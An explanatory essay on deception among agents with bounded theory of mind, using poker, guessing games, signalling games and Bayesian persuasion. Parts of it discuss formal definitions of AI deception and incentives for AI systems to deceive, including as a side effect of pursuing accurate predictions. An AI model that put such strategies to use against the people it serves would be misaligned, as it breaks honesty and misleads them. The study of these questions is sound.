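# Deception by agents with limited reasoning about other minds

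## What deception is, and how reasoning about another mind nests

Deception is deliberately causing another agent to hold a false belief, for some further end. It occurs in card games, bargaining, crime and war. Philosophers, economists, psychologists and computer scientists have all built theories of it. These theories commonly include a deceiver, who tries to cause the false belief, and a target, whose belief it is. The subject is difficult largely because the target may be thinking about the deceiver. A target who suspects a trick will discount what she sees, a deceiver who foresees the suspicion will allow for it, and the target may foresee that as well. This reasoning has no natural last step, but people, animals and computers all stop somewhere because they have limited time and memory.

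### Deception, lying and error

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of deceiving as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. Philosophers have proposed several amendments. One requires only that the deceiver not believe the claim is true. Under it, a man who has no idea whether a bridge is safe deceives his friend if he convinces her that it is safe and it turns out to be dangerous. Another also counts intentionally causing someone to keep a false belief. A third requires that the belief come from evidence the deceiver produced in order to cause it. Under this requirement, someone who convinces Ben that vampires exist by writing a book that purports to prove it has deceived him, but someone who instills the same belief by operating on his brain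 has not. If that is right, a deceiver has to work through the way the target draws conclusions.

The idea that deception serves a further goal comes from work on artificial agents. *Modelling Deception Using Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems* (Sarkadi, Panisson and colleagues, 2019) defines deception as the intention to make another agent believe something the deceiver thinks is false, in order to achieve an ulterior goal. A poker player who bluffs, for example, wants his opponent to hold a false belief only because it helps him win the pot. This definition includes failed attempts, whereas in ordinary English you have deceived someone only if they come to hold the false belief.

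Lying differs from deception, although the two often go together. On the traditional definition, to lie is to tell another person something one believes is false, intending that person to believe it. A lie can therefore fail to deceive, and can even be true. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner lies to his guards without deceiving them about where his comrade is. He tells them the comrade is hiding in the cemetery, believing this is false, and they find the comrade there.

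Deception does not require a false statement, or any statement. Someone can deceive by packing a suitcase or placing a large bet. A true statement can also deceive. When John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week, she answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for two weeks. This is true, but she went out with him the night before. In other cases, the truth deceives because the target expects a lie. Pavel, who is going to Pinsk, tells the distrustful Trofim the truth so that Trofim will conclude he is going to Minsk. This double bluff works only if Pavel has judged correctly how suspicious Trofim is.

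Deception also differs from error. A tennis umpire who sincerely but wrongly calls a ball in gives the player a false belief without deceiving her. A submarine crew that sends another crew the true position of a minefield does not deceive them if noise garbles the signal. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023) give both examples in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, where they try to distinguish such cases from deception without examining agents' internal states.

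They use a structural causal game, a diagram of a game with arrows from causes to effects. An analyst can alter one part of the diagram and work out what each player would then have done. Here, a player believes a proposition if she acts as though she knew it to be true and would have acted differently had she known it to be false. A player intends an effect if he made his choice in order to secure it. To test this, the analyst supposes that the effect will happen anyway and checks whether the player would still make the same choice. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) explains informally that an agent guaranteed the outcomes it wanted would not mind changing its policy. One player deceives another about a false proposition if he intends to bring about her decision, she believes the proposition, and he does not.

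A small war game illustrates the definition. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, and only he knows which. He defends or retreats, and then the target decides whether to attack, which she wants to do only if he is weak. The signaller gets 2 if he is not attacked, plus 1 if he makes the move that suits his type, which is defending if he is strong and retreating if he is weak. Suppose he always defends and she attacks only if he retreats. Neither can do better by changing strategy alone. A weak signaller gets 2 by defending, but would get only 1 by retreating because she would attack. If she were never going to attack, he would retreat when weak and get 3, so when weak he defends to keep her from attacking, which meets the test for intent. When he is weak, which happens one time in ten, she holds off as she would if she knew he was strong.

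This definition of belief is coarse because it ignores how confident the target is. She may act as though she were certain while correctly putting the chance of strength at 90 per cent, and it is open to dispute whether a player with correct odds has been deceived. Ward and colleagues argue that behaviour is what matters between agents with reasons to influence each other, but concede that it may not always reveal belief or intention. An earlier paper by the same researchers, *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022), does not require intention. It defines an incentive to deceive by whether one player gains influence over another only because the other cannot see some fact, and whether the other would act differently if she could. This broader definition also covers deception as a side effect, for example by a system that is pursuing accurate predictions.

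### Theory of mind and the scale of depth

Pavel's trick depends on theory of mind. Premack and Woodruff (1978), who studied chimpanzees, used the term for the capacity to attribute mental states, such as beliefs and intentions, to oneself and others. They called it a theory because nobody can observe these states directly, and because one can use them to predict what others will do. Because one can attribute beliefs to others, beliefs can nest. For example, Bob may have a belief about what Alice believes, and her belief may be about one of his.

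A hand of poker illustrates the nesting. Bob's hand is equally likely to be strong or weak, and Alice's hand beats a weak one and loses to a strong one. Bob can fold or bet an amount equal to the pot. In this simplified game he always bets a strong hand, so he only has to decide what to do with a weak one. If he bets, Alice can fold or call. Calling risks one pot to win two, so she should expect it to be profitable only if she thinks the chance that Bob's hand is strong is below two-thirds. On this deal Bob's hand is weak, and he wants Alice to think it is strong.

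| Depth | Player | Assumption about the other | Play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Either | None | Bob folds three weak hands in four; Alice calls every bet |
| 1 | Alice | Bob is at depth 0 | Reads a bet as strength and folds |
| 2 | Bob | Alice is at depth 1 and will fold | Bets every weak hand |
| 3 | Alice | Bob is at depth 2 and bets whatever he holds | Learns nothing from a bet and calls |
| 4 | Bob | Alice is at depth 3 and will call | Folds every weak hand |
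| 5 | Alice | Bob is at depth 4 and bets only strong hands | Reads a bet as strength and folds |
| 6 | Bob | Alice is at depth 5 and will fold | Bets every weak hand |

The left-hand column gives each player's depth of reasoning. A player at depth 0 does not model any mind, a player at depth 1 models the other as depth 0, and so on. Depth is also the number of nested beliefs needed to describe the player. For example, at depth 1 Alice believes that Bob's bets follow his cards, and at depth 2 Bob believes that Alice believes this. A player needs at least depth 2 to deliberately try to change the other's beliefs, because a player at a lower depth does not represent the other as having beliefs about him.

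Alice updates by Bayes' rule, which weighs each possibility by how well it predicts what she has seen. At depth 1 she thinks Bob bets all his strong hands and a quarter of his weak ones, so after a bet her probability that he is strong rises from 0.5 to 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.125), or 0.8, and she folds. Her calculation is correct, but Bob deceives her because he is at depth 2 and bets all his weak hands, not a quarter of them. At depth 3 she has the right figure, so her probability stays at 0.5 and she calls. The table also shows that bluffing does not steadily increase or decrease with depth. Bob bluffs at depths 2 and 6 but not at depth 4, so an onlooker who sees only the bluff cannot tell how deeply he has reasoned.

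*ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) formalises this recursion. A player's type combines its beliefs with its persona, which is its aims and what it can perceive. A player at a given depth assigns probabilities to the possible types of an opponent one step shallower. That opponent has beliefs about types shallower still, and so on down to a player who only reacts. The paper calls this last player DoM(-1), where DoM stands for "depth of mentalising". Its numbers are therefore one lower than those in the table, so DoM(0) is depth 1 and DoM(1) is depth 2. Economists' level k, or step k, corresponds to depth k.

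### Bounded rationality, equilibrium and common knowledge

Classical economics assumed an agent with complete information about its options, perfect foresight of their consequences and the ability to compute the best one. The economist Herbert Simon proposed replacing this agent with one whose rationality fits the information and computing power that real organisms have. He called this bounded rationality, a term that now covers a wide family of theories, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* explains. The statistician Leonard Savage illustrated the problem with the older ideal by noting that someone betting on a remote digit of π would have to compute that digit to comply fully with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Another step of reasoning about Alice also takes computation, and Bob may sensibly decide that the step isn't worth the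 effort.

Equilibrium is the standard way to end the chain. *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2004) gives it two requirements: each player responds as well as possible to what he believes the others will do, and those beliefs are correct. No row of the poker table meets both, because each player's best play depends on the other being exactly one step behind. The hand has an equilibrium in which Bob bets half of his weak hands at random and Alice calls half of his bets. After a bet, the chance that Bob is strong is then exactly two-thirds, so Alice expects the same from calling as from folding. Bob likewise expects the same from bluffing as from giving up a weak hand. Alice's beliefs about the odds are correct, although she will still misjudge particular hands.

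Arguments for equilibrium often assume common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a barbecue where two diners have sauce on their faces, and each can see the other's face but not her own. The cook announces that at least one person is messy and says he will keep ringing a bell until everyone messy has wiped her face. Both diners already knew that someone was messy, but neither knew that the other knew it. At the first ring, neither wipes her face. Each then reasons that the other would have done so if she had seen only clean faces, so her own face must be messy, and both wipe their faces at the second ring. The number of rings needed equals the number of messy diners, and each additional ring requires another layer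 of knowledge about what others know.

### Two models of limited depth

A guessing game shows how a player's choice can depend on how many steps of reasoning about others the player takes. Each of many players names a number from 0 to 100, and the one closest to two-thirds of the average wins. The average cannot exceed 100, so no number above about 67 is worth choosing. If everyone sees this, no number above about 44 is worth choosing either, and repeating the reasoning lowers the limit toward zero, the only equilibrium. Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, notes that this argument relies on common knowledge that all the players are rational.

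Nagel's alternative starts from a player at depth 0 who names 50, the average of random guesses. A player at depth 1 expects the others to name 50 and names two-thirds of that, about 33. A player at depth 2 expects 33 and names 22, a player at depth 3 names 15, and a player at depth n names 50 × (2/3)ⁿ. The guesses approach zero but never reach it, and they first fall below 1 at depth 10. This is the level-k model, in which each player gives the best response to opponents exactly one step shallower. Nagel used it to explain people's choices in the laboratory, where they rarely choose zero on a first try.

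The cognitive hierarchy model of Camerer and colleagues changes one assumption of the level-k model. A player at depth k believes that the others are spread over depths 0 to k − 1, in the proportions in which those depths actually occur. The proportions follow a Poisson distribution, f(k) = e^(−τ)τᵏ/k!, where τ is the average depth in the population. Depth-1 players make the same guess in both models, since only depth 0 is below them. With τ at 1.5, the value that Camerer and colleagues suggest for many games, there are three players at depth 1 for every two at depth 0. A depth-2 player therefore expects an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40 and guesses 27, where the level-k player guesses 22. At depth 3 the guesses are 24 and 15. At greater depths, the level-k guesses keep falling towards zero, while the cognitive hierarchy guesses settle near 22 because the population has too few deep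 reasoners to lower the average much further.

The two models differ in how certain Bob is about Alice's reasoning. In the level-k model, Bob at depth 2 is certain that Alice will fold, so he expects his bluff to win the whole pot. In the cognitive hierarchy model, he allows a 40 per cent chance that she is at depth 0, in which case she ignores what his bet might mean and calls. His expected gain from bluffing is then 0.6 of the pot minus 0.4 of the pot, or a fifth of the pot. If players averaged less than one step of reasoning, the bluff would lose money on average and Bob would do better to fold. A bluff can therefore fail because the target doesn't think about what the bet means, as well as because she reasons deeply enough to recognise the bluff.

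In both models Bob needs a view of how Alice reasons, but it is not obvious that every deceiver needs a view of how the target reasons. Sarkadi and colleagues require one. If an agent with no model of the target's mind causes a false belief, they attribute the result to something like a random action and don't call it deception. Ward and colleagues wrote their definition to avoid ascribing theory of mind to AI systems, and a player who learned his policy by trial and error could satisfy it. This disagreement over the word reflects a disagreement about mechanism, since the main accounts of deception differ on what a deceiver must know or compute about the target for deception to work.

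## The view that a fully rational target cannot be systematically fooled

Game theorists usually study communication in equilibrium, where the target is right about the deceiver's strategy. She doesn't know what he knows, but she knows how often he would send each message in each situation. In *Signaling Games*, Sobel (2007) requires that after any message the deceiver sometimes sends, the target update her prior probabilities by Bayes' rule, using his actual strategy. He can still mislead her on a particular occasion, but not systematically, because she has already allowed for the tricks he tends to play.

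### Messages between enemies

The case for this view is strongest when one player's gain is the other's loss and their messages are "cheap talk", meaning that the messages bind no one and don't directly affect payoffs. Suppose Bob tosses a coin to decide which of two boxes to hide a prize in. He then tells Alice "left" or "right", and she opens one box. If she finds the prize, she keeps it. Otherwise Bob keeps it.

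If Bob tells the truth seven times in ten, Alice should believe him, and she will find the prize 70 per cent of the time. If he lies seven times in ten, she should open the box he doesn't name, and she will find the prize just as often. Bob would do better to choose his word by tossing another coin, which lowers her success rate to 50 per cent and leaves her no reason to listen. He can't lower it further, because she can always ignore him and open a box at random.

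Crawford (2019) gives the general argument in *Deceived while Rational?*. If a message carries information, the target's best response to it raises her own payoff. Because the two players' interests are opposed, this lowers the deceiver's payoff, so he would do better to make his messages uninformative. So in any equilibrium the messages are uninformative and the target ignores them, which game theorists call a babbling equilibrium. The argument also applies to double bluffs. Pavel fooled Trofim by telling him the truth, but if Trofim had known how often Pavel tells the truth to distrustful people, he would either have benefited from that knowledge or learned nothing from Pavel's answer.

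An offer can carry information too. Crawford quotes a Damon Runyon character whose father warned him about strangers offering to bet that the jack of spades will jump out of a sealed pack and squirt cider in his ear. Nobody would offer such a bet without knowing how to win it. Milgrom and Stokey's no-trade theorem of 1982 formalizes this idea, and Crawford illustrates it with a game from an experiment by Isabelle Brocas and colleagues. The game has three equally likely states, A, B and C. The first player learns only whether the state is C, and the second learns only whether it is A. Each then bets or passes. If either passes, both get 10. If both bet, they get the following amounts.

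| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First player | 25 | 5 | 20 |
| Second player | 0 | 30 | 5 |

A first player who knows only that the state is A or B might bet because his two possible payoffs average 15. But the second player will pass in A, where she would get nothing, so he will find a taker only in B, where he gets 5. He should therefore pass. The second player can work this out. When she knows that the state is B or C, she will find a taker only in C, where she gets 5, so she should pass as well. If all players reason this way, no bet takes place.

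### Advice from someone with slightly different aims

Most people who talk to each other are not pure enemies. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied an informed player whose aims partly match those of the player he informs. Suppose an adviser knows the right amount for his client to invest, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The client wants to invest exactly that amount, but the adviser earns commission and wants her to invest 0.1 more. Each one's loss is the square of the difference between the amount she invests and the amount they prefer. If she believed exact figures, he would add 0.1 to each one. If she subtracted 0.1 to correct for this, he would add 0.2, so exact reports cannot keep their meaning.

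In one equilibrium, he tells her only whether the right amount is below or above 0.3. She then invests the middle of the range, which is 0.15 or 0.65. When the right amount is exactly 0.3, he would like her to invest 0.4, which is equally far from both. When it is lower he prefers 0.15, and when it is higher he prefers 0.65, so he has no reason to misreport. Crawford and Sobel proved that, under standard assumptions, in every equilibrium the informed player divides the range into intervals and in effect reports only which one contains the true value. In this example, three intervals become possible once his bias falls below a twelfth, while a bias of a quarter or more leaves only babbling, in which his report tells her nothing. If the players settle on the equilibrium with the most intervals, the client does better the closer their aims are.

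The adviser exploits what he knows by being vague. The client understands why and draws the right conclusion from what he tells her.

### Beliefs that are right on average

The view has a more general basis in Bayes' rule, which also covers costly messages and physical evidence. Let P(θ) be the target's prior probability for some state of the world θ, and let P(θ | m) be her probability for it after message m. Weighting each message by how often it occurs gives

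Σ P(m) P(θ | m) = Σ P(m and θ) = P(θ).

On average, her probability after the message therefore equals her prior. If some messages make her more confident that Bob's hand is strong, others must make her less confident, so Bob cannot raise her confidence on average with any strategy.

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, show how much a deceiver can still achieve within this limit. In their example, a prosecutor wants every defendant convicted, while a judge wants to convict only the guilty. Both know that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses what kind of investigation to run but must by law report the full result. His best investigation incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates 30 who are guilty and 30 who are innocent, and clears the other 40. An incriminating result raises the judge's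 probability of guilt to 50 per cent, just enough for her to convict. She therefore convicts 60 people, knowing that only 30 are guilty.

Her average probability of guilt is still 30 per cent, since 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. Among innocent defendants, it falls from 30 per cent to about 21. She is no worse off, because she decides 70 cases in 100 correctly, as she would by acquitting everyone. The prosecutor gets twice as many convictions as he would from an investigation that revealed the whole truth, without giving her any unwarranted belief. The example depends on the fact that he cannot distort the result. If he could report whatever he liked, he would claim to have incriminating evidence against everyone, and she would go back to acquitting them all.

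The averaging property also requires the target to be right about the deceiver's strategy. In the earlier poker table, Alice at depth 1 underestimated how often Bob bluffed, so every bet left her too confident that he was strong. Bob systematically deceived her even though she applied Bayes' rule correctly. The view excludes this case only by assuming that she would estimate his bluffing rate correctly.

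### Fireflies and the meaning of a signal

Natural selection can give a target the right probabilities without any reasoning on its part. In *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!*, Davis describes two imaginary species of firefly, one of which eats the other. A prey firefly approaches an unexplored part of the forest, which may hold a potential mate, a predator or nothing of interest. At first only mates flash, so a flash is proof of a mate. Then a predator evolves that copies the flash and eats the fireflies it attracts. Eventually the prey evolve to respond as if they had correct probabilities for the new conditions.

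| | Mate | Predator | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any flash | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| After a flash, before the prey adapt | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After a flash, once the prey have adapted | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

Davis first tries defining a deceptive signal as one that benefits the sender and lowers the target's probability for the true state. The predator's flash fits this definition at first, because it lowers the prey's probability for a predator from a sixth to zero when a predator is there. Once the prey have adapted, the flash means "mate or predator" instead of "mate", and it raises that probability to a third. By this definition the flash is no longer deceptive, although the predators are behaving exactly as before.

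The philosophers Don Fallis and Peter Lewis accept this conclusion, agreeing that the flash seems deceptive but denying that it is. Brian Skyrms and Jeffrey Barrett avoid it by separating what a signal means from the information it carries. They fix the meaning using only the cases where the two parties have a common interest, which here are the cases with a mate. The flash therefore still means "mate" when a predator sends it, so the predator's flash is false. Davis concludes that deception is parasitic on honest signalling and that too much deception reduces the signal to noise.

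One reader of the essay objected that its definition uses the wrong probability. When the adapted prey see a predator's flash, their probability of a mate doubles from a third to two-thirds, which draws them in. The reader gave a clearer example, in which a seeker doesn't know whether an object lies north, east, south or west. She asks a witness, knowing that two-thirds of witnesses help and one-third try to send people the opposite way. The object is in the north, and a hostile witness says "south". Her probability for north rises from a quarter to a third, which is closer to the truth, but her probability for south rises from a quarter to two-thirds, so she walks south. The objection is convincing, since a deceiver cares about the belief that the target acts on. The averaging property still holds, because a seeker who follows such directions will find the object two times in three.

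### Lying and deception in equilibrium

Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, defines both terms in a way that allows for rational targets. A message is a lie if its accepted meaning is false given what the speaker knows. Nobody needs to consider how the audience will take it. Deception does involve the audience: a message is deceptive if the deceiver could have sent another that would have left the target's beliefs closer to the truth. Formally, message m is deceptive in state θ if there is another message n such that

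μ(· | m) = p μ(· | n) + (1 − p) ρ,

where μ(· | m) stands for her beliefs after m, p is less than 1, n would have left her giving θ some chance, and ρ is a set of beliefs that gives θ no chance at all. In other words, m leaves her with the beliefs she would have had after n, diluted with beliefs that rule out the truth.

It follows that a target who ignores messages cannot be deceived by them, so there is no deception in the two-box game once Bob's words are random. There is also none when messages reveal everything the deceiver knows. When messages reveal only part of it, deception can occur in equilibrium, although the deceiver always has some strategy that avoids it. The adapted fireflies turn out to involve no deception, as Fallis and Lewis hold, because a predator that stayed dark would leave the prey believing that nothing was there.

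Lies can also occur in equilibrium without fooling anyone. Sellers who overpraise their goods and referees who overpraise their students make false claims that an experienced reader discounts correctly. In cheap talk, the payoffs don't tie words to their usual meanings. The adviser could say "above 0.3" when the amount is below 0.3 and "below 0.3" when it is above, and a client who knew this would invest exactly as before. Sobel shows that informed players can also reach every outcome in Crawford and Sobel's model by telling the truth vaguely, without deception, though the model doesn't require them to.

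A true message can still harm a rational target on a given occasion, even though such a target, in Sobel's words, "is not deceived 'on average'". When the right amount is 0.31, the adviser truthfully says that it is above 0.3, and the client invests 0.65. The other message would have led her to invest 0.15, which would have been better for her. She knows that this will sometimes happen, but she can avoid it only by ignoring him and always investing 0.5, which would raise her average squared error from 0.03 to 0.08.

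Other economists use the word differently. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani count a belief as false only if it conflicts with the prior information and the strategies that people actually follow, and they note that equilibrium excludes such beliefs. Whether a rational target can be deceived thus depends partly on the definition. The substantive part of the view, the claim about averages, is compatible with both definitions.

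### A bluff against a rational opponent

In poker, a deceiver can profit from a target who has all the odds right. In the earlier hand, Bob's cards are as likely to be strong as weak, and he can bet the size of the pot. The table shows what happens at different bluffing rates, assuming that Alice knows the rate and responds as well as she can. Her gain from calling is relative to folding, and all amounts are multiples of the pot.

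| Share of weak hands Bob bets | Share of his bets that are bluffs | Alice's average gain from calling | Her best response | Bob's average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −1 | Fold | 0.5 |
| A quarter | 1/5 | −0.4 | Fold | 0.625 |
| Half | 1/3 | 0 | Either | 0.75 |
| Three-quarters | 3/7 | 0.29 | Call | 0.625 |
| All | 1/2 | 0.5 | Call | 0.5 |

The middle row is the equilibrium already described for this hand, in which Alice calls half of Bob's bets. A third of his bets are bluffs, so when she calls, she wins 2 one-third of the time and loses 1 two-thirds of the time, for an average gain of zero. She is therefore indifferent between calling and folding, but how often she calls still matters because it affects how Bob plays. If she always folded, he would bluff with every weak hand, and if she always called, he would never bluff. When she calls half the time, a bluff wins 1 as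 often as it loses 1, so he is indifferent too.

Ferguson and Ferguson, in *The Endgame in Poker*, derive the general solution from this principle of making the opponent indifferent. If the pot is K, the bet is b and the chance of a strong hand is P, Bob should bluff with a fraction b/(K + b) × P/(1 − P) of his weak hands, and Alice should fold to a fraction b/(K + b) of his bets. With a bet of twice the pot, both fractions in the example rise from a half to two-thirds. If the bet equals the pot and Bob's hand is strong more than two-thirds of the time, he can bet every hand and Alice should always fold. Friedman (1971), in *Optimal Bluffing Strategies in Poker*, gives equivalent formulas and calculates that a player with a one-in-four chance of a strong hand should make a pot-sized bluff with a sixth of his weak hands.

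Bob bluffs on a quarter of all deals, and Alice folds the better hand to half of these bluffs. Each bluff is deceptive by Sobel's definition, since giving up would have shown her that his hand was weak. Bluffing at the best rate raises Bob's average winnings from half the pot to three-quarters. Their interests are opposed, but he still gains because a bet, unlike cheap talk, costs money when Alice calls with the better hand. That cost keeps his bets informative enough for her to fold to some of them.

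Bob doesn't need a model of Alice in particular to bluff her. If he bluffs with half of his weak hands, he wins three-quarters of the pot on average whether she always folds, always calls or mixes the two. He needs to know only the size of the pot, the size of the bet and the odds of a strong hand, which is why a poker program can bluff a stranger. If he knew that Alice folded too often, he could win more by bluffing more, but he could do worse if he was wrong about her.

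The solution assumes that both players agree on the odds and know the rules. Ferguson and Ferguson say it would be remarkable for real players to arrive at the same value of P after several rounds of betting. They also mention a California casino where someone watched the cards through a hole in the ceiling and passed the information to a player. An opponent who has never considered this possibility can't allow for it in her calculations.

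### Why deception between enemies succeeds anyway

The main difficulty for the view is that people who know they are enemies often deceive each other with signals that are easy to fake. Crawford points out that this works even in zero-sum games, where in equilibrium nobody should listen. His examples include the Allies' dummy army before D-Day. Experiments also count against the view. In the betting game above, where no bet should take place, about half of the choices Brocas and colleagues observed were bets. In laboratory versions of the adviser's problem, informed players exaggerate in the direction that would help them if the other player believed them, and the other player does believe them more than any equilibrium allows.

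One reply is that players need time to learn. Crawford, who does not think equilibrium explains these cases, grants that "even amoebas" can learn to play an equilibrium if the same situation recurs often enough. The fireflies show how this could happen without thought, and a regular poker player can count how often bluffs turn up. The reply is weaker where deceivers change their methods as fast as the target learns them, or where the situation is new to her, as it may be for every victim of a fraudster who never meets the same person twice.

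Another reply is that the target may be unable to tell enemies from friends. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, models repeated dealings with someone whose motives are uncertain. A friend always tells the truth. An enemy tells the truth at first to gain credibility, then lies once the stakes are high enough to be worth losing his reputation. The target is rational throughout. She believes him because most people with such a record deserve to be believed, and distrusting them all would leave her worse off than being betrayed occasionally.

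Another comment on Davis's essay shows how much a rare liar can gain when most people are truthful. Suppose 49 per cent of people are good and truthful, 49 per cent are evil and truthful, and 2 per cent are evil liars. You ask a stranger whether he is good, and he says yes. The chance that he is good rises from 49 per cent to 96 per cent, so if he is one of the liars, he has fooled you almost completely, even though your probabilities are correct. A second reader objected that strategic evil people would all lie, in which case you would learn nothing from the answer. They might not all lie, because in Sobel's model an enemy who lies today gives up the chance to tell a more valuable lie later.

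Reputation can thus explain why a rational target sometimes believes an enemy who might have been a friend, but not why the Germans would believe the Allies, who were clearly hostile. The Germans also could not have learned from experience how often the Allies staged false invasions of this size. In such a case, the target can get the deceiver's strategy right only by reasoning about him.

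## The view that no real agent can reason about other minds to the end

To see through the dummy army, the Germans would have had to consider what the Allies expected them to think. An equilibrium describes where such reasoning would end but not how anyone gets there, and many researchers doubt that any person or machine can. Some argue that it would take too much computation. Others argue that even unlimited computing power would not be enough, because agents who model each other run into contradictions, or because a target cannot always work out what to conclude from evidence that someone else chose to show her.

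### The cost of another step

Suppose Bob and Alice play a series of poker hands, and Bob plans five hands ahead. Each hand has four visible outcomes: he gives up, she folds to his bet, or she calls and sees either a strong hand or a weak one. That makes 4⁵ = 1,024 possible sequences. If Bob is at depth 1 and assumes that Alice follows fixed habits, he has to examine each sequence once.

At depth 2, Bob has to work out what Alice would decide in every hand he might reach. There are 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 341 such hands, and in each one a depth-1 Alice would examine 1,024 sequences of her own. If Bob also allows that she may be cautious, ordinary or reckless, he has to do this work three times, once for each type. Each further level of depth multiplies the total by 341 × 3 = 1,023.

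| Bob's depth | Sequences to examine |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 1.05 million |
| 3 | 1.07 billion |
| 4 | 1.10 trillion |

This count assumes that Bob knows what Alice believes at the start. If he doesn't, he must also consider her possible beliefs, which multiply even faster. Suppose she is at depth 1 and rates the chance of each of his three temperaments to the nearest tenth. She can do this in 66 ways, and she has one of three temperaments herself, so she could be any of 198 types. A depth-2 player can spread his own probabilities over those 198 types, again in tenths, in about 32 quadrillion ways. For a depth-3 player, the number of possible beliefs has 164 digits.

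ℵ-IPOMDP extends a 2005 framework by Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, who gave a general version of the first count. If an agent considers at most M models of the other agent at each level, reasoning through l levels amounts to solving roughly Mˡ single-agent planning problems. Even one of these can be very hard when the agent sees only part of its surroundings. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) lists partly hidden environments and strategic interaction among the things that make problems intractable, meaning that the time needed to solve them grows exponentially or faster with their size.

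Even simple models of an opponent can take a lot of computation to learn. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) discusses agents that model another agent as a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Learning the automaton from the other agent's behaviour is NP-complete, even approximately. For such problems, one can check a proposed answer quickly, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly.

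These results concern the worst case. Bob can reuse stored calculations, ignore unlikely sequences or examine a random sample. The argument about computation therefore doesn't set the same limit for everyone. In the poker example, it implies that a thousand times more computing power allows about one more step.

### Agents that model each other

Suppose Alice is at depth 1 and wants to predict Bob, who is at depth 2. His bet depends on how he expects her to respond, so she has to work out what a depth-1 Alice would do. She then sees that he bluffs with every weak hand, so she starts to call. But this puts her at depth 3, and Bob's model of her is now wrong. An agent therefore can't correctly model a deeper one while staying at its own depth. This follows largely from how the scale defines depth, and it leaves open whether two agents could be right about each other in some other way.

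habryka (2025), in *Diagonalization*, argues that they can't if each is trying to outwit the other. Suppose two players of rock-paper-scissors predict each other perfectly, and each chooses the move that beats the prediction. Alice predicts that Bob will choose rock, so she chooses paper. Bob predicts paper, so he chooses scissors, which contradicts her prediction.

The contradiction arises only because the players act against each other's predictions. A reader pointed this out, and habryka revised the argument in response. The reader added that agents can reason about each other without an endless regress. For example, a Python program can print a Java program that prints the original Python program, and neither is bigger than the other. The contradiction also requires predictable moves. If both players choose at random with equal odds, each can know the other's odds exactly and gain nothing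 from knowing them. This is the game's equilibrium, and *Diagonalization* accepts that players who predict and counter each other must end up in an equilibrium if there is one.

*Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2015) explains a deeper problem that Adam Brandenburger and Jerome Keisler found in 2006. They use "assumption" to mean a player's strongest belief, the one that implies all his others. Suppose Alice believes Bob assumes that she believes his assumption is wrong. Is the assumption she attributes to him true?

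If Alice believes that Bob's assumption is wrong, she knows that she believes it. She also thinks Bob assumes that she believes it, so she must believe that his assumption is right, which is a contradiction. If she doesn't believe that his assumption is wrong, she knows that too. She still thinks Bob assumes that she does, so she must believe that his assumption is wrong, which is again a contradiction. Alice therefore can't think that Bob assumes she believes his assumption is wrong.

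Brandenburger and Keisler used this paradox to prove that every model of two players' beliefs leaves out some assumption that one could make about the other, even among those that basic logic can express. Counting is enough to prove a simpler version. If Alice has three possible types, Bob could assume that her type belongs to any of eight sets, so he needs eight types to cover every assumption. Those eight types form 256 sets, so Alice would need 256 types to cover every assumption about Bob. Bob would then need even more, and so on without end.

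A faster computer would not remove these gaps, but they may not matter much in practice. In 2005, Mariotti, Meier and Piccione constructed a model that has no gaps for a more restricted class of assumptions. Alice can also decide whether to call a bet without holding paradoxical beliefs about Bob.

### Best replies that no computer can find

Even a player who knows exactly how her opponent will behave may be unable to compute the best reply. In *Non-computable Strategies and Discounted Repeated Games*, Nachbar and Zame (1996) proved this for many games that repeat forever, with later rounds counting for less, including the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In these games, some strategies that a computer can follow have no best reply that a computer can follow.

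Earlier work had mostly modelled bounded players as finite automata. Every automaton has a best reply that is also an automaton, but Nachbar and Zame point out that there may be no automaton that can find it. They showed that using Turing machines, the most powerful standard model of a computer, would not solve this problem.

A simplified example shows how a best reply can exist without being computable. In round n, Alice guesses "yes" or "no", and Bob's computer starts running program n from a numbered list of all programs. If that program ever prints the other answer, she pays a fine. A perfect list of guesses exists, because each program prints "yes", "no" or neither. But no computer can produce that list, because if one could, someone could write a program that looks up the guess for its own number and prints the opposite.

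Alice can still do almost as well as possible by working out the best replies for the next hundred rounds and ignoring the rest, which count for very little. She can make her loss as small as she likes by looking further ahead, although the calculation takes longer. *Discounted Repeated Games Having Computable Strategies with No Computable Best Response* (2022) adds that the result matters only if the troublesome strategy is part of an equilibrium, because otherwise a rational opponent would not use it.

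### Evidence that someone else has chosen

A target's beliefs are right on average only if she allows for how the deceiver chooses his messages. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagines a clever arguer hired to sell a box that may contain a diamond. The arguer points out that the box has a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds. He must tell the truth but can leave things out, so a buyer who can't see the box has to consider both how likely it was to have the stamp and how likely he was to mention it.

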